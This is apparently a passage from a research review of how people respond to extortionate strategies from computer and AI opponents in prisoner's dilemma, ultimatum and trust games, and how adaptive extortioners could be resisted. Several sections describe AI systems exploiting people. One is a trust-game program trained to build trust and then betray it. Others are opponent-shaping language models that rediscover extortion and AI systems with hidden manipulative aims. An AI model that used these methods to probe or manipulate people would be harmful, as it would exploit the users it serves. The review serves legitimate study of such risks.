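Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that people cannot escape extortion by self-interested opponents and risk "extinction" in 70% of cases. The data come from 50 people who made ultimatum offers to two computerised responders. One was programmed to value mainly its own share, and the other was also programmed to avoid inequality. In each of 120 rounds per responder, the person chose one of two offers, and the responder accepted or rejected it.

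To turn this into something like a prisoner's dilemma, Pulcu counted a person as cooperating when they chose the offer that seemed more likely to be accepted, and a responder as cooperating when it accepted. Pulcu then estimated how often each side cooperated after each outcome and projected these rates forward indefinitely. The self-interested responder finished ahead of the person in 70% of the projections, and the other responder did so in 14%. "Extinction" only means finishing behind in such a projection. The average difference between people and responders was not statistically significant.

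We can learn very little from these data about whether people refuse extortion. Press and Dyson compare the person facing an extortioner to the responder in an ultimatum game, who can turn down an unfair offer. The people in these data were proposers, so only the computer could refuse. Choosing an offer that is likely to be accepted is also a sensible way to make money, whatever one thinks of the other side. Pulcu also checked all 100 pairings for a true ZD strategy and found none.

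### Experiments that would separate the motives

No published experiment with an extortionate program seems to have been designed to separate these explanations, but fairly small changes to the existing designs could do it. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Change to the experiment | If people learn short-sightedly | If people object to unequal earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the program's earnings | Refusal continues | Refusal falls |
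| State the program's strategy and what each reply earns | Refusal falls | Refusal continues |
| Pay the program's earnings to a real person | No change | Refusal rises |
| Charge both sides a small fee each round | People settle on partial cooperation | No change |

Experimenters would hide the program's earnings by showing people only their own payoffs for each combination of moves. A short-sighted learner would play as before, because they never use the other side's payoffs. Someone who dislikes being behind could no longer tell whether they were behind. But people would still see the program's moves, so anyone who answers defection with defection out of habit would also continue to refuse. Persistent refusal would therefore count against fairness as the explanation, but it would not prove that people learn from rewards.

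Telling participants the program's strategy removes the need to learn it. The experimenters could list the program's chances of cooperating and show what each side would earn on average from different replies. Some people would still make mistakes, as they did in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, so a second group should get the same information about a generous program. People should make mistakes with both programs but object to an unequal split only with the extortionate one.

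Paying the program's earnings to another participant would again give players someone to envy or punish, while keeping the strategy fixed and known. Experimenters could also vary the rate of pay. If the recipient got the mutual-defection payoff plus only a third of the program's surplus, the recipient and the player would earn the same on average however the player behaved. The program's moves would be identical, but the player would have no inequality to object to. Varying the rate would also separate how cheap it is to punish from how unfair the terms are, which no extortionate strategy can do by itself.

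The fee would test a prediction made by Spanknebel and Pawelzik. Their learner moves toward extreme cooperation rates because every payoff above zero strengthens the move that earned it, even the single point from mutual defection. If people had to weigh their payoffs against an explicit cost, poor results would weaken a move, and the model predicts that people would settle at intermediate cooperation rates. Charging both players the same fee would not change the gap between their payoffs, so someone who cared only about that gap would have no reason to behave differently.

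Spanknebel and Pawelzik also propose measuring directly how people's probabilities of cooperating change during a game. In their simulations, about 500 people playing 200 rounds each were enough to recover the general pattern of learning. At 15 seconds a decision, each session would take 50 minutes.

Researchers could do some of this with the data they already have. Comparing how often aware and unaware people forgave a defection in the first ten rounds would show whether knowing about the program changed their initial behavior. Researchers could also check what people did after defecting against a cooperating program. Earning 5 points makes a short-sighted learner more likely to defect again, whereas someone who only wanted to even the score would have less reason to.

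## Does it matter that the opponent is a machine?

People gave in to extortion in the long game, but that experiment cannot show whether they did so because their opponent was a machine or because its strategy was fixed. Experiments with other games compare human and machine opponents more directly, and they suggest that people treat machines differently in ways that could help or hurt an extortioner. People sometimes accept worse terms from a machine than from a person, but they also tend to give machines less and exploit them more readily.

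### Unfair offers from a computer

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) is the classic source for the idea that people reject unfair ultimatum offers less often from a computer than from a person. The usual explanation is that a computer did not choose to be unfair, so there is nobody to punish.

A more recent experiment found the same pattern. In *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, Zenkić and colleagues (2023) asked 908 Europeans how they would respond to an offer of half of €16, paid in 800 one-cent coins. They rejected it 17% of the time when it came from a person and 10% when it came from a computer. But the split was equal, so only the coins made the offer unfair.

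Other experiments have found no difference. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) used a version of the ultimatum game with a third player who receives a share but has no say. Responders accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of other people's. When an offer was unfair to the responder but fair to the third player, the median acceptance rate was 29% for the computer's offers and 33% for people's.

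Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested how people respond to a recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At the University of Osaka, 78 people played ten rounds of bargaining over 100 points. A third of them bargained with each other and the rest with the AI. A player who rejected the opening offer could make a counteroffer, and a third and final offer could follow. Points lost value with delay, and in the second stage they were worth only 40% as much to the first responder.

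GPT-5.4 offered 40 points almost every time it opened. A responder could not gain by rejecting this offer, because even a counteroffer that kept all 100 points would have been worth only 40. A person who gives in to the mild extortion program gets the same share.

Overall, people accepted offers below 50 points about equally often from the AI (86.0%) and from other people (85.3%). In the last five rounds, however, they were significantly less likely to accept an unfair offer from a person than from the AI. People who bargained with the AI also reported less anger and disappointment. With only 26 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference over the whole game.

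Two larger studies suggest that people may be slightly less tolerant of unfairness when an AI acts for someone else. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games online. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of participants, who kept the resulting earnings. The lowest ultimatum offer that people would accept averaged 4.17 points when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

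The other study measured norms instead of behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, offered 2,658 people in the UK and the US a bonus for correctly guessing how most others would judge various choices. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an ultimatum offer from a language model acting for a person than to reject one from a person. So the older finding is a poor guide to how people will respond to an AI bargaining on someone's behalf.

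### Taking advantage of machines

A more consistent finding is that people give less to machines than to other people. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for their partner and 56% when the partner decided. They also made lower ultimatum offers when ChatGPT would respond (4.53 points, against 4.81 when the partner would). In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, opening offers averaged 38.2 points to the AI and 41.7 to people. Participants proposed an equal split to the AI 9 times in 130 and to another person 27 times in 130.

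A person might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to profit from that. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) separated these motives by asking 402 people to predict each partner's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Each partner had a label showing its gender and whether it was human or AI.

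Participants cooperated 47.8% of the time with partners labelled as AI and 50.7% with those labelled as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their reasons for defecting clearly differed. Participants expected their partner to cooperate in 41.1% of defections against an AI, compared with 29.9% of defections against a human. This kind of exploitation therefore made up about 21% of all choices with AI partners and 15% with human ones, while defection out of distrust made up about 31% and 35%. These differences largely cancelled out, so much of the effect doesn't appear in the overall cooperation rates.

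Distrust of machines was stronger in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. The motive may depend on the game or on what people have recently heard about AI.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

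These players did not know how they had been labeled, so the gap cannot come from people acting differently because they were labeled as machines. The gap also showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. An extortionate machine profits only if people cooperate, so it could gain little if people are generally less generous to machines.

### Cooperating with GPT-5.2

A repeated prisoner's dilemma is closer to the extortion experiments, because people can respond to what the machine has already done. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 180 people played against GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, and 54 played against each other. Those facing the AI knew it was an AI.

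Each person played seven games. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted about five rounds on average. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

Some people could not communicate with the AI, some chatted with it once before each game, and others chatted with it before every round. The human pairs also chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how many people followed each of six standard strategies. The table shows four of these strategies.

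| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's cooperation rate | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the other player defects once | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |

Without chat, many people took advantage of the AI. It cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, and the person defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down. A single chat ended most of this exploitation. With chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person, so a machine partner is not always at a disadvantage.

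People's strategies matter more for extortion than their cooperation rates do. With chat before every round, people seemed to reciprocate with a person but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. An extortioner gains most from unconditional cooperation, because the other player never retaliates when it defects. With the payoffs in this experiment, an extortionate program with a ratio of three to one would earn about 31.9 points a round in a long game against someone who always cooperated, while that person would earn 22.0. Against tit for tat, both sides would end up with 17.

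However, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit for tat rather than extorting people, so a person who always cooperated with it usually earned the full 30 points, the same as the AI. Cooperating therefore did not require people to accept an unequal split or forgive many defections.

That also makes the strategies hard to identify, as Anwar and Georgalos warn. If neither player defects, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves. In the condition with an AI and chat every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, and the person had usually defected first. The AI defected first in at most about six of that condition's 378 games. An extortionate program defects far more often, even against someone who always cooperates.

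Unconditional cooperation was more common with AI partners than with human partners (40% against 15%), but the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The difference in tit for tat is much clearer, but some of it may come from other features of the experiment. People had up to 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds with each other, and the two groups came from different universities. When the AI stated a strategy in the chat, it nearly always said that it would answer defection with defection. People may have kept cooperating because they believed this, rather than because they were willing to put up with a machine's defections.

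The results for a single chat suggest that people would respond very differently to extortion. They cooperated about as often, but the strategy that fitted most of them was to cooperate until the AI defected once and then defect for the rest of the game. An extortionate program that opened with a defection would lose such a person's cooperation after one round. An extortioner could therefore earn very different amounts from two groups with almost the same cooperation rate, and an experiment with a cooperative AI cannot measure that difference.

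### How the two tendencies affect an extortioner

Caring less about how a machine fares compared with oneself could explain two seemingly opposite reactions: accepting unfair terms from a machine and exploiting one. A person who thinks only of their own money accepts a machine's unfair ultimatum offers and defects against it in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

Against an extortionate program, this selfishness leads a short-sighted person to defect and a far-sighted one to cooperate fully. An extortioner therefore benefits from people caring less about fairness only if they also learn that cooperating earns them more over time.

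That could explain why telling people about the program gave extortion a lead in Wang and colleagues' long game but not in their short one. But knowing that the program could not change could explain the pattern just as well.

If people are ready to exploit machines, that should also lower a generous program's score more than an extortionate one's, because only the generous program keeps cooperating some of the time with someone who always defects. The extortionate program could therefore score higher than the generous one partly because people exploit generous machines, even if they are no more willing to accept an extortioner's terms.

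People who expect a machine to defect have little reason to try cooperating, and an extortionate program that opens by defecting seems to confirm their expectation.

People may also avoid playing with a machine. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei and colleagues (2022) describe an ultimatum game experiment with 480 people in which responders could choose their opponents. Fu and colleagues report that many preferred to bargain with a human even when this cost them money. Participants in the extortion experiments had no such choice, so those experiments probably overstate what an extortionate machine could earn when people can easily choose another opponent.

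### Who receives the machine's earnings

The students who gave in to Wang and colleagues' program were not making another person richer. A commercial AI product would usually earn money for someone, and people may respond differently if they know this.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about it. They then compared several arrangements in an experiment with 1,198 people. In one game, the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give the other. People were willing to share almost twice as much when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings as when they had no information about this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human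 Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. People without this information tended to assume whatever suited them.

In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

Fu and colleagues also varied whether the AI's earnings could affect anyone's pay in their bargaining experiment. Half of the people who played GPT-5.4 knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. In the other half, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned from someone else, instead of their own earnings. Rejecting an offer in this group therefore risked taking money from another participant who had done nothing wrong. The acceptance rate for the AI's unfair offers was 86.0% in the first group and 97.6%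 in the second.

This is a large change, but it amounts to 18 rejections in one group and 3 in the other. Each group had only 26 people, and each person made about five such decisions, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference. The experimenters also told people only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, leaving them to infer that the AI's earnings could go to another participant. Most people seem to have understood the rule, but anyone who thought they might be paid their own opponent's earnings had a selfish reason to accept.

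People making offers to the AI were not more generous when it had a human beneficiary. Their opening offers averaged 38.2 points without a beneficiary and 38.3 with one. Similarly, in the three-player experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled as AI earned less whether the instructions described them as independent or as acting for a person, by £0.160 a round in one case and £0.148 in the other.

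The beneficiary's role may explain why the results differ. In the Osaka experiment, the person who might receive the AI's earnings had no part in its offer. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT stood in for the other player, who had sometimes chosen to let it decide. People still cooperated less and set a slightly higher minimum for ultimatum offers, even though rejecting an offer would cost that player money.

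A company that used an extortionate program to increase its profits would be more like a player who had chosen to delegate than like an innocent bystander. People could blame the company for the terms and hurt it by refusing them, so they might refuse more often than the students who knew they faced a program with nobody behind it.

An experiment could test this by paying an extortionate program's earnings to another participant and varying whether that participant chose the program. Paying only bystanders would not be enough, because people who objected to the unequal split might still cooperate to avoid hurting someone who was not responsible for it.

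## Would refusal work against an extortioner that adapts?

The programs in the extortion experiments kept the same rules however people responded, so refusal cost people money and could not change what the programs did. A company using extortion for profit would have reason to watch its earnings and replace a rule that earned too little. The strong extortion program earned less than the other three in Germany, and a system that could change its rule would probably have abandoned it. Refusal might then bring people better terms, as Press and Dyson suggested when they compared the game to an ultimatum. But a system that learns from refusal can also learn how much it can take before people refuse.

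### Making fairness the extortioner's best reply

Press and Dyson fixed the extortioner's strategy and let the other player adapt. Chen and Fu instead fix the other player's strategy and let the extortioner adjust χ, the ratio of its surplus to the other player's, to raise its own earnings. They call the fixed strategy "unbending" if raising χ always lowers the extortioner's earnings. The extortioner then does best by lowering χ to 1, where both players earn the same. The definition also requires that φ, the second parameter of an extortionate strategy, not affect earnings, so the extortioner cannot recover its losses by changing φ.

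Generous strategies are unbending. Suppose a person follows a generous rule that keeps their own shortfall from 3 points at twice the extortioner's. The extortioner's rule keeps its surplus over 1 point at χ times the person's. Both relations must hold at once, and only one pair of average payoffs satisfies them. The extortioner's average is:

extortioner's earnings = (4χ − 1) / (2χ − 1)

| χ | Extortioner's earnings per round | Person's earnings per round |
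|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

When the extortion factor χ rises, the person loses more than the extortioner does. But the extortioner also loses, so one that cares only about its own earnings will lower its demands.

### Some kinds of refusal reward greed

An adaptive extortioner would learn different things from other ways of refusing. The next table shows what it would earn per round in a long game by choosing the strong program (χ = 3), the mild program (χ = 1.5) or tit for tat (χ = 1).

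| Person's play | Strong extortion | Mild extortion | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Average pattern in the German experiment | 2.07 | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| Strong generous rule | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| PSO Gambler | 1.91 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

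Someone who always defects punishes the extortioner severely but gives it no reason to prefer fairness, because the extortioner earns 1 point whatever it demands. Someone who cooperates at random half the time rewards greed, because the extortioner can defect more without losing any of that cooperation.

A person who plays tit for tat rewards fairness only when the extortioner gives up its whole advantage. The extortioner would gain nothing by halving its demands, so one that experiments with small changes might never discover that it would earn more by being fair. Chen and Fu treat tit for tat as a boundary case of their unbending strategies.

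The German students mostly answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If one person consistently followed their average pattern, an extortioner would earn more by becoming fair. Conditional cooperation could therefore push an adaptive extortioner toward fairness even if people never noticed the extortion. The incentive is weak, though, because tit for tat would earn only a quarter of a point more per round than strong extortion. Scores also vary so much by chance that the extortioner would need roughly 400 rounds with each rule to detect the difference reliably.

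The strong generous rule gives a clearer signal, and it protects the person against other strategies as well as extortionate ones. No strategy can average more than 3 points a round against it. If an opponent did, the rule would ensure that the person also averaged more than 3, but the two players together can earn at most 6 points a round.

PSO Gambler is harsher, and a strong extortioner earns over a point less per round against it than it would by playing fair. PSO Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting the other player, 52% of the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. A machine-learning method called particle swarm optimisation produced the rule, according to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024).

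Holding out against an extortioner means earning less now for the chance of earning more later. A person who plays the strong generous rule against strong extortion earns 1.50 points a round, compared with 1.91 for giving in. If the extortioner then becomes fair, the person earns 3 points a round. In a 60-round game, holding out would therefore earn more in total if the extortioner changed by about round 43. The programs in the laboratory were fixed, so holding out against them would never have earned more than giving in.

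### When an unbending strategy works

Refusal works only if the extortioner wants to earn as much as possible, rather than to finish ahead. In Becks and Milinski's experiment, the human extortioners who competed for a bonus did not cooperate more when their partners resisted, because the bonus depended on their lead. A generous player also does badly against an opponent that never adapts, because the strong generous rule earns less against constant defection than it would by defecting too.

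Whether a strategy is unbending can also depend on the payoffs. Chen and Fu's abstract gives win-stay, lose-shift as an example of an unbending strategy. It repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. But their analysis finds that it is unbending only if T + S is less than 2P, and in the laboratory games T + S was 5 and 2P was 2. With those payoffs, a person who played win-stay, lose-shift would give the strong program 2.36 points and the mild one 2.15, which would encourage an extortioner that adapts to demand more.

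Finally, the person has to hold out longer than the extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues note that in earlier theoretical work, extortioners succeeded only if they stuck to their strategy or changed it more slowly than the other player did. Chen and Fu model this contest by letting the two sides learn at different speeds. The other player gives in if the extortioner changes much more slowly, a result close to Press and Dyson's, but the extortioner becomes fair if the other player changes more slowly. They report that even fast learners can enforce fairness if they remain partly unbending.

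Unbending strategies can also influence players who are not limited to extortion. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) finds that they can train an opponent to cooperate fully or to play a forgiving version of tit for tat, if that opponent responds only to the other side's last move. But in Chen and Fu's simulations, certain unbending strategies led a selfish learner either to cooperation or to constant defection, depending on how the learner began.

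People may not need to know any of these strategies. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a game in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. When they paired their fair-minded learner, which weighs equality against joint earnings, with a selfish one, most simulations ended in mutual cooperation, compared with only about 6% when both learners were selfish.

The fair-minded learner manages this by taking the small risk of occasionally cooperating even when both sides have been defecting. By making this cooperation conditional, the learner can make cooperating profitable for the selfish player too. If people refuse extortion because they care about fairness, this is a good reason to expect refusal to work on a machine that learns. However, the simulated learners kept revising their strategies until neither had accepted a change for 10,000 steps, while a real person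 and machine might have only a few dozen rounds to learn from.

### An extortioner that learns what people will accept

An unbending person accepts nothing less than an equal split in the long run, but most people seem to have a lower limit. In the ultimatum game, the average limit is about 27%. Suppose someone applied this limit to extortion, cooperating fully when their share was at least that large and defecting otherwise. An extortioner that discovered the limit would lower χ from 3 to about 2.7 and earn 3.67 points a round, only slightly less than the 3.73 that strong extortion earns from someone who always cooperates. The person would therefore gain very little by refusing worse terms.

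An adaptive extortioner learns from refusals the smallest share a person will accept, so the person gets a fair split only if they refuse anything less. People could try to appear stricter than they are, but they would have to keep refusing shares they would otherwise accept, and lose earnings by doing so, for as long as the extortioner kept testing them.

The trust game at Trento suggests where such limits might lie. D'Arcangelo and colleagues compared trustees who followed similar extortionate strategies with and without a visible record of how often they cooperated. Trustees with a visible record received more cooperation than those without one if they cooperated more than 75% of the time in round-by-round play, or more than 50% of the time when both sides submitted rules in advance. The human trustees had to guess these levels, but a machine could find them by trying different rates on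 many people.

A machine could also play generously until cooperation became a habit, then slowly introduce defections. The extortionate programs opened with a defection instead. In Spanknebel and Pawelzik's learning model, players who forgive enough defections at the start go on to cooperate fully with an extortioner, so a generous opening could matter a great deal. No experiment with the extortionate programs has tested this sequence on people.

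A machine could also choose whom to extort. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's choices in two tasks in which a machine tried to steer them. How people chose before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60, and 36% of people were resistant. An exploiter would find that prediction useful, though it leaves almost two thirds of the variation between people unexplained. But in these tasks people pressed buttons for rewards or in response to signals, and had no unfair partner to refuse, so those who were easy to steer may not be the ones who give in to extortion.

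### A machine trained against a model of people

Research on machines that exploit human learners starts with an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a program to earn as much as possible from people in a repeated trust game, then tested it on 209 people.

The game has ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any amount of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. The investor breaks even if the trustee returns a third. Here the person was the investor and the program was the trustee. The program could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

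A program learning by trial and error needs far more games than people can play, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it in stages:

1. They had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random.
2. They trained a neural network to predict each investment from the person's earlier investments and the repayments they had received. This network served as a simulated person.
3. They had the program play the simulated person repeatedly. The program's reward in each round was whatever it kept, and it learned which repayments brought in the most over all ten rounds.
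4. They put the trained program in front of new people. During each game, the network followed the person's choices and passed its summary of them to the program, which used it to set the next repayment.

The program learned to build trust before exploiting it, repaying generously at first and then cutting its repayments sharply. If a person invested only about 20% of their money in an early round, the program might return 75% to encourage them to invest more. In the last round, when it had nothing more to gain from trust, it returned nothing.

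*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares people with language models, reports that the program earned an average of 273 units from people, significantly more than a random trustee earned. If people had invested everything and the trustee had always returned half, each side would have earned 300. Like most of the extortioners in the laboratory, the program earned more than the people it played but less than it would have earned in a fair partnership.

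People could have kept all 200 of their own units by never investing. Given the program's 273 units, they averaged more than 200 only if they invested more than about 137 units over the ten rounds.

The program responded to each person's history, but it did not revise its strategy after playing real people, so a refusal could not change what it had learned from the simulation. The simulation was based on people who had faced random repayments. Its training data therefore did not show how people react to someone who wins their trust and then systematically betrays it, and Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can fail in situations outside the training data. The program did slightly worse against people than against the simulation.

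This kind of exploitation depends on a good model of the particular learner. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between two buttons, and a program controlled when each gave a reward. The program had to assign both buttons the same number of rewards over the 100 trials, but it got people to choose a target button 70% of the time by placing the other button's rewards in trials when people were unlikely to press it. When Dezfouli and colleagues simulated this program against a standard learning algorithm instead of people, the figure fell to 55%, hardly better than chance.

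The same method produced a trustee that aimed for equal earnings. In a test with 155 other people, it left a smaller earnings gap between the two sides than the profit-seeking or random trustee did. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes an algorithm that learned through repeated play with people recruited online. Each person tried to keep a circle on the screen, which represented their cost, as small as possible, while the algorithm aimed for the outcome that was best for them. Whether an adaptive machine exploits people therefore depends on what its designers reward it for.

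Learning agents have also discovered extortion without people to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that rediscovered ZD extortion after training to influence how their opponents learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained this way averaged 3.96 points a round, while its learning opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. No published experiment appears to have tested such an agent on people, who might stop cooperating long before their earnings fell that low.

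### When people act through AI agents

If a person lets an AI agent negotiate or trade for them, whether an extortioner is refused depends on the agent's habits. Zhang and colleagues used the method of Dezfouli and colleagues to train a separate profit-seeking trustee against each of four language models, then had each trustee play its model 50 times. The models were all older ones, and they differed widely.

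GPT-3.5 kept investing despite poor repayments, and its trustee earned 377 units, more than the 300 it would have earned from full investment and equal splits. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they finished ahead of their trustees, even though the trustees occasionally offered high repayments to keep them investing. Gemini-1.5 also finished ahead of its trustee, with 224 units to 205.

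But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were just as cautious with a trustee that aimed for equal earnings, and both sides earned little. People did much better with that trustee because they responded to its fairness. An agent that refuses everyone can't be exploited, but it gives up the gains from cooperation and gives its partners no reason to be fair.

The models' caution in one task also did not protect them in another. In the two-option task, the programs got GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the target option 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 70% for people and 68% for GPT-3.5. These three models were easy to predict because they rarely tried the other option once they had settled on one.

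Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, came closest to repeating the extortion experiment with AI agents. They had five small open language models (7 to 12 billion parameters) play the four programs from the German experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, for the usual points. The table shows how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The last column shows how much less it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

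| Player | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop in cooperation after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 points | 47 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 points | 9 points |
| gemma-3-12B | 7 points | 14 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 points | −28 points |
| People in the German experiment | 34 points | – |

The first three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their average difference of 29 points looks similar to the human one, but one model distinguished between the programs much more sharply than people did, one resembled people and one barely distinguished between them. Llama cooperated more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. The last column has no exact human equivalent. The closest figure is the 59-point gap between how often the German students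 cooperated after any cooperative move and after any defection.

Even where a language model's results match people's, its reasons may differ. Jung and colleagues quote Qwen's working from one game, in which it estimated that the program cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, and defected. It treated the program's cooperation as a fixed probability and ignored the effect of its own move on the next round. The working shows a failure to look ahead and no sign of an objection to unfairness.

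In a further test, Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen that the best move in a single round might not lead to the highest total score. The gap between its cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. It cooperated more steadily with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed quickly, though cooperating would have earned it more there too. Qwen answered nearly every betrayal with defection, and the extortionate programs open by defecting, so the two probably got stuck in mutual defection, as would happen with a person playing tit for tat.

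The reminder barely affected Llama, whose difference went from −12 to −10 points. The paper's summary makes the effect on reasoning models look larger than it was, because it compares the average of all three reasoning models before the reminder with Qwen's result alone after it.

Jung and colleagues regard a large difference between the programs as a strength and describe indiscriminate cooperation as "passive compliance". That judgement makes sense if the opponent might change. But full cooperation earns the most against these fixed programs, so an agent that refused extortion as firmly as Qwen did would lose its user money. A small difference is also ambiguous, because a model that always defected would score the same as one that always cooperated.

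The models played a game half as long as the German students' and, unlike the students, knew its exact length and had instructions to maximise their total score. Much larger models may behave differently from these five.

An adaptive extortioner could exploit the differences between models. If thousands of people use the same agent, an extortioner that finds the agent's limit once can use it against all of them. But developers could give an agent an unbending strategy, and fatigue or fear would not make it give in. None of the five models was trained or instructed to follow such a strategy.

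### What the laboratory left out

Extortion should usually be weaker when its targets can switch to a fairer partner. It becomes stronger when the extortioner is the one who can leave, as Hilbe and colleagues found when they let some players replace their partners. A dominant platform that can suspend its users is closer to the second case.

People in the experiments could not tell the programs why they were refusing. If they could, they could demand an equal split from the start instead of conveying that demand through dozens of costly defections, which should help refusal work against a program that adapts. But the program could also make promises and excuse its own defections, so it is uncertain whether communication would make refusal more effective overall.

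A persuasive machine would probably get more people to give in. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people and found that AI systems with hidden manipulative aims could sway their financial and emotional decisions. Systems with only such an aim were about as effective as those also given established psychological techniques. The trial did not involve a repeated game, where people would have many chances to see that the machine's words did not match its moves.

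If the stakes were a thousand times larger, the roughly €3.80 that each German student gave up against strong extortion would become €3,800. Fewer people could afford to refuse on principle, and they would have more reason to work out that cooperating earns them more. Both effects favour giving in to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. But larger stakes also make better terms more valuable, so some people might hold out longer against an extortioner that can change.

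An extortioner with thousands of partners loses little when one of them refuses, and it may hold firm so that others don't learn that refusal works. Suppose it must use the same rule for everyone, and that people either always cooperate or follow the strong generous rule. Strong extortion would then earn more than fair play unless at least 59% of people followed the generous rule. Above that level, their refusal would also protect those who always cooperate. If the extortioner can treat each person differently, it can be fair to those who refuse and keep extorting the rest. It needs hundreds of rounds to tell these groups apart, but it would collect them far faster than any one person could learn about the extortioner.
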